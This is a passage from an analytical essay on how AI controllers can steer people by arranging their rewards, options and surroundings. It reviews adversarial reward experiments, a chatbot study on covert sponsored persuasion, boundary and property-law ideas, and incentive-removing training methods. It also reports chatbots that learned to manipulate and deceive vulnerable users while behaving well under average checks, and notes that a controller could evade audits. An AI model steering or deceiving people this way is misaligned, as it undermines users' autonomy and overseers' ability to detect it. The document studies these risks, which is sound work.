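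The researchers built the program in two steps. They first trained a "learner model" on data from 484 people who had played without anyone adapting the rewards to them. This model is a recurrent neural network, which reads events in order and keeps a running summary of them. It uses a person's past choices and rewards to estimate the probability of each possible next choice.

They then froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. In many simulated sessions, the adversary earned a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. It learned by trial and error how to time the rewards to earn the most points. Simulation made the method practical, since training against real people would have required far too many of them. When a real person played, the learner model tracked that person's choices and passed a summary to the adversary, which then assigned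 the next rewards.

The researchers tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time. The two squares had equal numbers of rewards, so an even split would have been natural.

Simulations suggest how the adversary did it. A person sees only the result of the square they pick, so a reward on the other square goes unnoticed. The adversary began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the person had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards by assigning them when the person was unlikely to pick it. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the person there and saved rewards for later. If they strayed, it rewarded the target more often until they came back. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try elsewhere. With that player, the adversary put a reward on the other square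 immediately after each such try, when the player had just left.

To the person, the target seemed to give better rewards. They responded sensibly to what they saw, which the adversary controlled. As with Nora's stars, none of this would count as infiltration in Critch's sense.

The same method worked on a different kind of behaviour in a second experiment, where people had to press the space bar for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of 350 trials. Although this adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and used no information about the person playing, people made slightly more errors, averaging 11.7 compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary had put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people are more likely to slip.

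The third experiment was a game of trust over ten rounds. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could send some to a trustee, played by an adversary. The researchers tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One version of the adversary learned to earn as much as possible for itself. It returned a lot in the early rounds, much less once people trusted it, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that chose at random.

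Another version learned to equalize the two players' total earnings. When a person sent 10 units, it returned about 30% of the tripled amount, which left both with about 20. It also made generous repayments early to encourage larger investments, because it could not equalize earnings if the person sent very little. The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with the random trustee or the selfish one. This version and the selfish one differed only in the goal the researchers gave them. Both built people's trust in the opening rounds, so an observer who watched only those rounds might struggle to tell them apart.

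### A competition to steer people

The square-choosing task came from a contest in which Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit reward schedules that would make people prefer one of two options. Each schedule had to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 choices. They wanted to know whether using mathematical models of choice, which they called choice engineering, would beat psychological rules of thumb. Entrants could fix the whole schedule in advance, from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities, or write a program that responded to each person's choices.

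Simulations by Dan and Loewenstein show how important it is to have the right model. Their simulated chooser used Q-learning: it kept a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picked the option with the higher estimate. The table gives the share of choices that went to the target.

| How the designer set the rewards | Fixed in advance | Adapting to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| With the correct model of the chooser | 64% | 70% |
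| With a different model | 53% | 52% |
| By a simple rule: the target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | not tested |

A designer with the wrong model did worse than one with a simple rule, and adapting to each choice didn't help. Dezfouli and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. Their adversary trained for humans moved a Q-learner to only 55%, and one trained for Q-learners moved the human-based model to 58%. Steering someone in this task depends mostly on knowing how that kind of chooser learns.

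With real people, the winner depended on the type of schedule. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, including inertia and following recent trends. That schedule beat those that relied on Q-learning or intuition.

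This seems to describe the schedules fixed in advance. Two doctoral students designed an adaptive program from a psychological hunch, and *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that it brought people to the target 69.8% of the time, more than any other entry, fixed or adaptive. Even among the fixed schedules, the engineered ones had no clear lead over the intuitive ones. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the students, reports that their best intuitive schedule reached roughly 64%, which was not significantly different from the winning fixed schedule.

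The program was designed on the hunch that people like finding patterns. It first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and finally fifth, so that anyone who kept clicking could work out the rule and then enjoy seeing it change. If they tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The program hid most of the other option's rewards by placing them on turns when the person was almost certain to click the target, and left the rest for the end.

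Steering reduced the rewards people earned in this experiment. They averaged about 25, no more than they would have got by clicking at random. Those who split their clicks fairly evenly earned 28, while the rest earned 24.6. In Nora's invented app, by contrast, steering raised her winnings, because the controller could give out any number of stars.

A handmade rule did as well as Dezfouli's trained adversary on almost the same task, with both at about 70%, so steering people this far doesn't require a neural network. The trained adversary's advantage is generality. The same procedure also produced the ordering of shapes and the two trustees, without anyone first having to invent a theory of attention or trust.

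### Placement and persuasion in AI shopping

Online shopping is somewhat closer to daily life than clicking on squares for a cent, and more of it now goes through AI chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Because these books were chosen at random, they suited the readers no better than the others, and a reader choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

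Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models of early 2026 and showed its suggestions in a row. In one version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In three others, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to take sponsored books. One of these three included a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

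Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
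| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of arrangement, and that effect was weak. The search page's result was not significantly above chance. The chatbot's result was significantly above chance, by about seven points, but did not differ significantly from the search page's. These effects are small given how much shops and search engines charge for placement. People who could read a description of each book seem to have paid little attention to its position. The very low detection scores in these rows aren't surprising, because there was little steering to detect.

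The other three rows are mainly about persuasion, which falls outside steering by arrangement. The two partly overlap, though, because choice architecture includes how a controller describes the options. Salvi and colleagues found that the persuading chatbots used about 67 more words for a sponsored book than for the others. The two tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. Nearly every conversation included praise for the sponsored books, so the researchers couldn't tell how much it contributed. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these associations don't prove that dull descriptions caused the choices.

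Still, describing an option dully is very close to arranging a person's surroundings. A controller that writes two lively paragraphs about the job it wants Nora to take, and one accurate line about each of the others, has told her nothing false and hasn't argued with her. It would be worth testing how much this changes people's choices without the praise and the caveats.

Labels helped less than the researchers had predicted. The warning and the labels together lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published margins of error are consistent with a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to a fall of about 12 points. The comparison is also less secure than one within a single experiment, because the people with labels took part in a separate study two weeks after those without. But more than half of people who had read a warning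 still took a sponsored book, and by the researchers' score, nearly two in three would fail to spot the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label without treating the chatbot's advice as advertising.

In this experiment, the chatbot's influence fell by about 20 points when it hid its intent. It became less personal and described the other books less flatly, but it still doubled the rate expected from chance.

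The researchers also offered each person one dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced real conviction, which seems too strong. The average book cost $7.40, and roughly two-thirds of people preferred a dollar, so most people in every group can't have cared much about the book they had chosen. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let people decide again. The share who kept the book fell by 1.2 percentage points after the search page, 3.2 after neutral placement and about 5 after persuasion. Five points out of 35 is about one in seven of those who had kept their book, so a noticeable minority minded how they had come to choose it.

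### From a hundred clicks to a life

The tuned experiments lasted no longer than a short session, and people had little at stake. The two squares were worth the same, so nobody had a reason to resist the target. The 70% figure therefore measures how far a controller can move someone who doesn't care. If Nora loved playing the cello, a clever pattern of small rewards probably wouldn't make her an accountant. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn that their effect may not carry over fully to ordinary decisions, which are more complex, but they add that they chose several details of their program arbitrarily and that a better version could do more.

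The adversary also decided every reward people could get in the task. In daily life, people also get rewards from sources other than the controller, and in the two-button calculation the effect shrank quickly once most of the stars came from elsewhere.

However, no experiment let a controller use all its tools together, and small effects can compound over several steps. Suppose Nora will join a firm only if she meets someone who works there, applies and then accepts the offer, and each step would otherwise happen half the time. Her chance of joining is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If a controller can raise the chance of each step by 1.4 points, the nudge units' average, her chance of joining rises to only 13.6%. If it can raise each step to 70%, her chance of joining rises to 34%, nearly three times the original figure. The result depends heavily on the size of the effect at each step, which nobody has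 measured for steps like these.

Salvi and colleagues point out that people who use the same shopping assistant for months might come to trust it more or become suspicious. Growing trust could be exploited, as in the trust game, where the selfish trustee behaved well just long enough to make its later behaviour profitable.

In the square-choosing task, a far better predictor of people probably wouldn't steer them far more strongly. The adversary trained against Q-learners had an almost perfect copy of its target and still reached only about 73%. The budget of 25 rewards for each square limited it more than prediction errors did. Dezfouli's adversary got 70% from real people, so a perfect model might have gained only a few more points, unless it found differences between individuals that the learner model had missed.

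Outside the laboratory, a controller rarely has to reward wanted and unwanted behavior equally. Better prediction should help most where today's models are poor, such as in predicting which of a thousand possible acquaintances Nora would grow fond of. Nobody can currently steer someone reliably by choosing their friends, perhaps mainly because nobody can make that prediction. Ordinary nudges have had weak results, but their designers knew little about each person and sent nearly everyone the same thing. Those results are decent evidence about what a council can do with a letter, but not about what a controller could do if it knew each person well.

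### Whether steering would show up in the data

Dezfouli's learner model was trained only on data from people whom nobody was steering, so it could easily have failed once the adversary pushed people into unfamiliar situations. Dezfouli and colleagues discuss this problem and tried to limit it by keeping the network small. The model was roughly right, predicting that people would choose the target 76.4% of the time when they actually chose it 70% of the time. It may have overestimated because the new people differed from those in its training data.

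Steering of this kind is a problem for any safeguard that tests whether people have become hard to predict, as Dalrymple's test for a pierced boundary does. The steering relies on ordinary habits, so a model of those habits continues to work, and people can even become easier to predict. If someone picks one of two squares 50% of the time, a forecaster who knows only that rate is uncertain by one bit per choice. At 70%, the uncertainty falls to 0.88 bits. An alarm triggered by rising prediction error would not sound. A more detailed comparison might still reveal something, because a rough match between the predicted and actual averages doesn't prove that the model got individual choices right.

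A 2026 study, *Attractor Inversion*, suggests looking at people's habits instead of the errors. George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to behaviour in the square-choosing and space-bar tasks, then examined where each network's preferences settled. When a network fitted to ordinary players is repeatedly shown the same event, in which it picks the first square and gets nothing, its preference settles slightly against that square, with about a 44% chance of choosing it. In a network fitted to steered players, that chance settles at about 75%. This suggests that steered people had come to stay with an option through a run of failures, which fits the adversary's habit of rewarding the target only occasionally.

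George and colleagues also found that 36% of people resisted the steering, and that these people had started out close to indifferent. This agrees with the two-button calculation, in which Nora was hardest to steer when the stars made no difference to her. Across individuals, starting point and susceptibility had a correlation of −0.60. This may overstate the relationship, because if researchers measure susceptibility as a change from the starting point, people with unusually low starting points will tend to show larger changes even when steering affects everyone equally.

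On this basis, they propose an audit that would fit a small network to each user's activity logs, find where the network's preferences settle, and flag users who fall outside the range for people whom nobody is steering. The audit could detect what an error alarm misses, without access to the controller's plans. But it would need long records of similar choices, which exist for someone's feed but not for their career. It would also need a comparison group of unsteered people, which may be hard to find if nearly everyone uses the same few platforms. And a controller that knew the permitted range could steer each user to its edge without being flagged.

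## Whether the protected sphere can be extended to a person's surroundings

An audit of people's habits can detect steering only after it has started, but moving the boundary outwards might prevent it. If Nora's protected sphere included her home, street, friendships and feed, a rule against crossing her boundary would forbid a controller from rearranging any of them.

Critch never limited boundaries to the skin. The examples in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* include two social groups that keep away from each other. When a reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked about someone who destroys all your food sources without touching you, Lakin replied that a membrane could cover this if it extended to property rights. But someone then pointed out that most people's food belongs to a farmer. Nora also doesn't own the shops, the café or the feed,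 and employers decide whom to offer jobs. A boundary around her property would protect her flat but almost none of the things the controller uses.

### Too narrow or too wide

The commenter who doubted that any definition of a membrane could work argued that a narrow membrane leaves easy ways to harm someone, while a wide one overlaps with everyone else's. The commenter gave the absurd example of a membrane the size of an American state. Other people would have to pierce it constantly just to live there, and the rule could excuse them only by assuming that everyone had agreed. The framework would then depend on "implied consent" rather than on the membrane.

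Suppose Nora and her neighbour Omar each have a boundary that includes their whole street. Nora wants café tables on the pavement, and Omar wants quiet. If a boundary gives its owner control over what is inside it, no arrangement of the street can respect both boundaries.

A weaker boundary would give each resident only a veto over changes. Residents can all hold this veto without contradiction, but it tends to make the street hard to change. If there are fifty residents and each would independently accept a given change with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. The veto would also protect whatever arrangement existed when the rule began. If the controller had already arranged the street by then, any resident who liked the result could stop the others from undoing it.

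Nobody could live under such a rule for long, because shops have to restock and people move house. To allow ordinary life, the rule would have to include a presumption that residents consent to most of what their neighbours do. That presumption would cover a greengrocer who moves the oranges to the front of the shop, and also the controller who does the same to influence Nora.

The dilemma is much less serious for bodies, which don't overlap, so it is no reason to give up the narrow boundary. It also doesn't prove that every intermediate width fails. Another participant in the discussion conjectured more cautiously that a rule about the membrane that doesn't refer to what is inside will probably be either too weak to keep out an adversary or so strict that it damages what the person wants, because most rules chosen without knowing what people want won't suit them. If that is right, designers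 have to learn about people's preferences to widen a boundary sensibly, and boundaries were supposed to make learning about them unnecessary.

### Layers and weights

Several participants tried to keep the wide boundary by making it uneven. One suggested that a person's membrane has different dimensions, some of which extend over things the person cares about or needs to survive. Another wanted to add up all the possible membranes in the world, weighted so that individual humans make up most of the total.

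Weights would help when claims differ in kind. Suppose a rule gives a weight of 100 to a person's body, 10 to their home and 1 to their street. If the noise from Nora's café tables keeps Omar awake in his bedroom, his claim to his home outweighs her claim to the street by ten to one. But if they disagree about the colour of the street lamps, each has a claim of 1, so the weights don't settle the dispute.

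Weights are also awkward for steering, which usually consists of many small changes far from the person's body. If the weights aren't added together, a controller can make as many changes to Nora's street as it likes. If they are, a hundred changes to her street count as much as one crossing of her skin, even if the shopkeepers there made them over a year without any plan for her.

Layers could also cover relationships. One participant argued that two friends who work well together form a being with a membrane, and that families, companies and cities do too. On this view, a controller who talked Nora's friends into moving away would have damaged something protected without touching her or them. But friends also leave because they want to, and the same participant accepted that such a membrane can dissolve without anything going wrong for the people involved. An observer would have to find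 out why a friend left before deciding whether anyone had violated the friendship.

### Boundaries drawn by law or custom

In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono, founder of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, accepts that people have to choose some boundaries. A human body may have one intuitive boundary, but people could draw the limits of property or of a town's authority in several ways, and culture, local law and custom determine which they use. Miyazono sees an advantage in this, because engineers could build AI systems to respect boundaries the law already protects, without waiting for agreement on better ones. Miyazono also guesses that boundaries nobody has to choose may be enough to keep people alive.

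This gives up part of the original idea, since Critch warns that "boundary" doesn't just mean an arbitrary constraint or a social norm. For a street, that seems acceptable, because we couldn't determine by measurement who should control the pavement anyway.

The law settles most disputes like Nora and Omar's by dividing the space. Nora controls her flat, Omar controls his, and the city council controls the pavement, so each place has only one authority. But when a city is divided into separate plots, someone can buy a great many of them.

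### Buying the land around a house

Suppose Nora owns a small house, and a company buys all the land around it, including the road. The company lets her cross its land only if she takes a job with one of its tenants, so she must either accept or stay home and go hungry. Because the company never touches her or enters her property, it doesn't cross a boundary drawn around her body and property.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, raised this possibility as a difficulty for his own defense of a minimal state. He pictured each person as having a line around them "in moral space" that limits what others may do. A rich and malicious person could trap an enemy without crossing that line by buying all the surrounding land. Buying a right of way in advance would not solve the victim's problem, because a path across the first ring of land may lead only to a second ring, so Nozick asks,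 "exit to where?" A theory of rights also should not depend on whether the victim owns a helicopter to escape in.

Nozick's solution is a limit on ownership, or proviso, adapted from John Locke, who required anyone claiming unowned land to leave "enough and as good" for other people. Nozick's proviso counts other people's loss of the freedom to use a thing as they did before, but not their loss of the chance to acquire it. If an acquisition makes people worse off in that way, the owner doesn't get a full property right unless they compensate those people. The proviso covers purchases too, so no one may claim or buy up all the drinkable water in the world. By the same reasoning, the company may not close its ring around Nora if that leaves her worse off.

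Whether Nora is "worse off" depends on what her situation is compared with, and Nozick admits that this baseline needs more investigation than he gives it. If the company's terms lead her to a well-paid job and good friends, she may be better off than before it bought the land, and the job might count as compensation for the lost road. The proviso would protect her from the malicious enemy Nozick had in mind, but it might allow a generous controller to decide where she goes.

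In *Freedom and Property*, published by Mises Daily, Frank van Dun complains that libertarians tend to trace every social problem to some violation of property rights. He imagines a planet called Quasi-Earth, where everyone respects those rights and all the roads are private. Road owners could still refuse to let a man leave home, or charge him whatever they liked. Van Dun thinks it absurd to say that this respects the man's freedom. He therefore proposes a "free movement" proviso, under which owners have no right to stop people from moving between their own property and any place where they are welcome.

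Block (2010), in *Van Dun on Freedom and Property*, objects that this is a right to use other people's property, much like a right to be fed at their expense. If Nora may demand a road, he argues, she could equally demand a car and petrol. He also says an encircled owner is not really a prisoner, because the owner may lawfully leave by tunnel or helicopter, whereas a prisoner breaks the law by escaping. He adds that sensible buyers would take out "access insurance", and that a road company would gain nothing by trapping its customers because it makes its money from traffic.

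The point about incentives is reasonable for an ordinary road company, but less reassuring about a controller that wants something other than tolls. Block also later withdrew support from part of his own case. In *Nozick on Geographical Regulations* (2025), he agrees with Nozick that a defence of free markets can't rely on helicopters, because it should also hold for periods before anyone had them.

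The same article says that Nozick's scenario implies a need for government regulation, but it omits the last sentence of the passage it quotes, where Nozick refers the problem to his proviso. Its most useful objection is that land isn't special. A malevolent rich person could equally arrange for nobody to hire the victim, lend them money or sell them food. Block means this as a reason not to worry about encirclement in particular, but it also describes what Nora's controller could do if it chose. If encirclement is wrong, it's hard to see why doing the same with job offers would be fine.

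Block accepts one exception. Someone who claims a ring of unowned land must let other people through to claim the unowned land inside it. Kinsella (2009), in *Van Dun on Freedom versus Property and Hostile Encirclement*, explains that van Dun objects to trapping a person, while Block objects to keeping people away from unowned land. Kinsella has also shown that Block's exception has strange results. On an island divided into three strips, the person at one end may not cross the middle strip to visit a friend at the other end, even if the friend has invited them, but may cross it if the friend dies and the far strip becomes unowned.

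Dominiak (2019), in *Must Right-Libertarians Embrace Easements by Necessity?*, argues that the exception has to be wider, because absolute property rights would otherwise contradict one another. Nora owns her house, so she has a right to enter it. If the only way in crosses the company's land and she has a duty not to cross that land, then she has a duty not to enter her own house. She can't have both a right to enter and a duty not to, so the company can't have a right to exclude her while there is no other route. Dominiak denies that this makes the company serve her, since it only has to refrain from stopping her. Block still rejects the extension as incompatible with the sanctity of private property.

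Dominiak's argument seems good, and it gives even people who care only about property a reason to protect something outside a person's own plot. But it protects only a path, so the company could grant Nora hers, own everything on both sides of it, and choose what she passes each day. Van Dun's proviso protects more, but it only lets her reach places where she is welcome, and her controller can influence who welcomes her.

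### What the courts have asked

An English court decided a dispute of this kind in *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707). Keeble lured wild ducks into nets at his decoy pond and sold them, and his neighbour Hickeringill fired guns to scare them away. Keeble didn't yet own the wild ducks, and his complaint was not about trespass. Chief Justice Holt still found for him because Hickeringill had set out to ruin his trade. Holt added that a neighbour who opened a rival decoy could lawfully have drawn off the same ducks. Likewise, a new school may attract an old school's pupils, even if that empties the old school, but nobody may use guns to frighten them away.

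The test in *Keeble* was therefore motive, together with the means used, and it didn't matter that the harm came from outside Keeble's land. Nora's controller mostly attracts her to things, so it looks more like the rival decoy than the man with the gun. (Keeble's own business was steering from outside, and the law protected him, not the ducks.)

Almost two centuries later, the House of Lords took the opposite view of motive in *Bradford Corporation v Pickles* (1895). The city of Bradford got some of its water from springs fed by water seeping under Pickles's land. Pickles started digging on his land to divert that water, apparently to make the city buy him out. The Lords decided that an owner may take water that seeps underground in no fixed channel, and that a bad motive does not make a lawful act unlawful. Pickles won because he was digging on his own land and the city had no right to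 the water before it reached the springs.

Much of what reaches Nora is like that water. She has no right to a particular job offer, a post in her feed or an introduction to a stranger. A platform that diverts them within its own system is in roughly Pickles's position, and under the ruling in his case its motive wouldn't matter.

In *Bird v Jones* (1845), organisers had closed off part of the footway on Hammersmith Bridge in London for spectators at a boat race. Bird climbed into the enclosure, and the police stopped him from walking on through it, though he was free to go back and cross on the other side. He sued for false imprisonment and lost because he had another way out. One of the judges said that a prison may be large or small, "but a boundary it must have". Lord Denman dissented, arguing that if Bird had a right to go forward, it did not matter that he could go somewhere else.

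The majority's rule makes sense for imprisonment, which would otherwise include every blocked pavement, but it gives almost no protection against steering. A controller that closes every route except one decides where Nora goes, but under the rule she is not imprisoned, because one route is still open.

Exits also matter for easements of necessity, which are rights to cross someone else's land that arise because there is no other way to reach one's own. It isn't enough that the other route is inconvenient. In English law, the two plots must also once have belonged to the same owner, who divided them. Nora might therefore not get such an easement against a company that had bought its land from strangers, though any right of way she already had would normally survive the sale.

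Courts developed these rules for people with roughly similar abilities, and more than one rule can apply to the same facts. An AI that followed existing legal boundaries, as Miyazono suggests, would have to keep Nora's right of way open and could not frighten customers away from her business. But it would be free, as Pickles was, to cut off whatever reached her across its own land.

### A say over what the AI wants

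Cederborg, who imagined an AI hurting Steve without piercing his membrane, would extend the membrane to cover the decision of which preferences about Steve the AI adopts, rather than more of the world around Steve.

Cederborg considers a powerful AI that acts on its own and takes its goal from billions of people, under the same rules for everyone. Steve's membrane can't include everything he cares about, because other people care about the same things. For example, he and thousands of others might disagree strongly about how the AI should treat a historical monument. But the membrane has to prevent the AI from having the goal of hurting Steve, because an AI with that goal will find gaps in the membrane that no human designer could. The membrane can't do that if Steve has no say in the process that sets the AI's goals concerning him.

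This extension avoids the overlap on Nora and Omar's street. Each of them has a say over the AI's preferences about them individually, and neither gets a boundary around the street. Some preferences refer to both of them, such as a preference that they become friends. Both can have a veto over such a preference without contradiction, because the AI can always do without it, whereas the street has to be in some condition.

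Cederborg contrasts this with a proposal by Dalrymple, in which people would negotiate only over actions that leave everyone at least as well off as if the AI did not exist. Suppose two people among billions each regard the other as a heretic, and each finds it unacceptable for an AI to exist and not punish heretics. No action could satisfy both, so none would be permitted. Under Cederborg's extension, neither fanatic could veto actions on these grounds, because each one's demand concerns someone else.

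Cederborg calls the extension necessary for reliable protection in this setting, but not sufficient. An AI with no wish to hurt Steve could still treat the monument in a way that made him wish nobody had built it. Cederborg uses the example of Gregg to show how little a necessary condition can guarantee. Gregg believes that any AI must torture heretics, a group that includes most of humanity, so an acceptable AI must be one that he rejects. But he would also reject an AI that tortured everybody, so his rejection doesn't prove that an AI is safe. A necessary condition is still useful for discarding proposals that clearly fail it.

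The proposal is aimed at malice, but it might do more than a ban on harm would against an AI that steers people with good intentions. "Nora should take this job" is a preference about Nora, however kindly the AI means it, so she would have a say before the AI adopted it. The same goes for wishes the AI picks up from other people, such as her mother's wish that she live nearby. Asking Nora before the AI begins to act also helps, because it hasn't yet had two years to shape her answer, but that advantage disappears if the AI asks her again later.

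How much Nora gains depends on how detailed the preferences are. She might readily accept an AI's preference that she be healthy and employed. The AI could then choose her employer, friends and evening classes as means to that end, without adopting any further preference about her that she could refuse. She could also insist on a say over the means, but these include the order of products on a shelf and the timing of an email, so the AI would have to consult her about nearly everything it did near her. Omar would have the same right, so each of them would again hold a veto over what happens on the street.

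Some controllers have no preferences about Nora. An AI that runs a shop may have the sole goal of selling more of a certain cereal. It would still learn her habits and arrange the aisles accordingly.

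## Whether steering itself can be forbidden or defended against

A second group of remedies targets the steering and leaves the boundary where it is. The cereal-selling AI has a reason to steer Nora because it earns more when she buys more. Designers can try to remove that reason, lawmakers can ban certain techniques, and Nora could get an AI of her own to protect her.

### How an AI comes to gain from changing someone

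Suppose an AI runs Nora's feed, shows her one post a day and gets a point whenever she clicks. She clicks on half of the gardening posts and 30% of the celebrity gossip. But after a month of nothing but gossip, she would develop a taste for it and click on 80% of it. Over 360 days, gardening earns the AI 180 points. Gossip earns 9 in the first month and 264 in the other eleven, a total of 273. An AI that maximises its points over the year will therefore change her tastes, even though nobody told it to.

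The AI's choice of posts reaches its reward by two routes:

AI's posts → Nora's clicks → AI's points

AI's posts → Nora's tastes → Nora's later clicks → AI's points

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI as having an "instrumental control incentive" over something if the AI can get more reward by influencing it. The paper shows that, for a single decision, a diagram of this kind allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. The lower route passes through Nora's tastes, so the AI can have a reason to change them.

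Language models respond to this kind of incentive in training. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded chatbots for approval from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the problem. The chatbots manipulated users through conversation, so the study is evidence about the incentive more than about arranged surroundings.

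### Taking the reward away

Penalising the AI for giving Nora bad tastes would require someone to specify which tastes are bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid this by removing the AI's incentive to influence her tastes at all. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action, and they give political beliefs as an example.

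A path-specific objective counts only the reward that reaches the AI by routes that avoid the delicate part. For Nora's feed, the designers would estimate how her tastes would develop under some default, and score every post as if her tastes had followed that course whatever the AI did. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making the estimate by simulating a default policy the designers trust, using a rule for how tastes usually change, or freezing her tastes at their present state. With frozen tastes, a year of gossip is worth 0.3 × 360 = 108 points and a year of gardening is still worth 180, so the AI shows her gardening.

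The scoring has to be done in a simulation or rest on extra assumptions, because no experiment can show how Nora would respond to a year of gossip if her tastes stayed as they would have been without it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent shoves the person into the water and collects 10. The researchers then declare the person's position delicate and train the agent as if the person will stay put. Shoving now seems to achieve nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

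If the person falls in for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, since an agent should adapt to changes it didn't seek. Such adaptation is less welcome in Nora's case. An AI trained this way would have no reason to make her lonely, but if her best friend happened to move away, it could still use her loneliness to sell her something.

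### What the method leaves in place

An AI can also change people without having any reason to. Suppose Nora had already been clicking on 60% of gossip posts when she arrived. An AI with a path-specific objective would show her gossip because she likes it, and her taste for it might still grow until she clicked on 80%.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the new objective in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten kinds of article, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some. The method protects people only if their delicate features are also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because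 they already withstand influences from many directions. They admit that stability is hard to prove, and that the content someone finds most interesting might also radicalise them.

The method is even less effective against steering through circumstances. Suppose the designers of the two-button app declare Nora's habits delicate. The controller's plan uses the stars to influence her presses, which earn the controller its reward, and never changes her habits. The new objective therefore removes none of that reward, and the controller still gets her to press left 89% of the time.

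The designers could declare the stars delicate too, and the controller would then have no reason to hand them out selectively. That works for an app with two buttons, but an AI that helps people find work has to act on Nora's circumstances, because the job offers that reach her are part of them. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. Deciding which parts of a person's surroundings are delicate would be about as hard as deciding how far to extend that person's boundary.

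It may be simpler to choose a reward that doesn't depend on what Nora does. An AI that earns points for giving her a complete and accurate list of vacancies gains nothing when she accepts one. Many businesses would refuse this design because they buy such systems to influence what customers do.

A more recent method, *MONA* (2025), trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which can take the longer term into account. *MONA* proves that such an agent has reason to control only the state its present action leads to, whereas an ordinary agent can have reason to control every later state. The AI running Nora's feed would then get no credit for the clicks that a month of gossip makes possible later, unless the overseer approved of the plan.

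This stops schemes that take many steps to work, but many kinds of steering are quick. In the two-button app, a star after a left press raises the chance that Nora's next press is left from 20% to 90%. If one step of training covers both a star and the press that follows it, a controller that plans only one step ahead will give stars exactly as before.

### Penalising changes in preferences

When a system changes people's preferences as a side effect, the remedy should target the change itself, whatever caused it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change people's preferences, and penalising it for changes that nobody has judged safe.

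The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences were represented as directions, like compass bearings. Users got more out of items that matched their own direction, and they gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected to see. The researchers deliberately made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so that a recommender could earn more by moving people toward those preferences.

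The penalty needs a standard of comparison. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have used the preferences people would develop if they had access to all content and could process it. Nobody can observe those preferences, so they defined "natural" change as what happens when a recommender picks items at random. The penalised recommender had to do well by users' current, starting and natural preferences, with equal weight on each.

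An unpenalised recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users towards one narrow region. It scored 7.49 by their current preferences, but −0.08 by their starting preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. With the penalty, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, so users ended up with content they would also have liked at the start. Engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but which would matter a great deal to a company that sells advertising.

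Those figures come from training directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train on a model learned from records of past behaviour. The researchers tried this with 10,000 recorded sequences of ten choices each, and the penalty still worked, with engagement falling by only 14%. The learned model ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the unpenalised one's total across the three standards, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. This is worrying because the error was larger for the recommender that was more important to detect.

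A random feed is also a strange stand-in for life without a recommender. The preferences of someone like Nora, who had just moved, could naturally have changed in many ways depending on whom she met. And the penalty applies only to preferences, so a controller that left hers alone but changed which jobs she could find would incur no penalty.

### Why no single rule for changing preferences works

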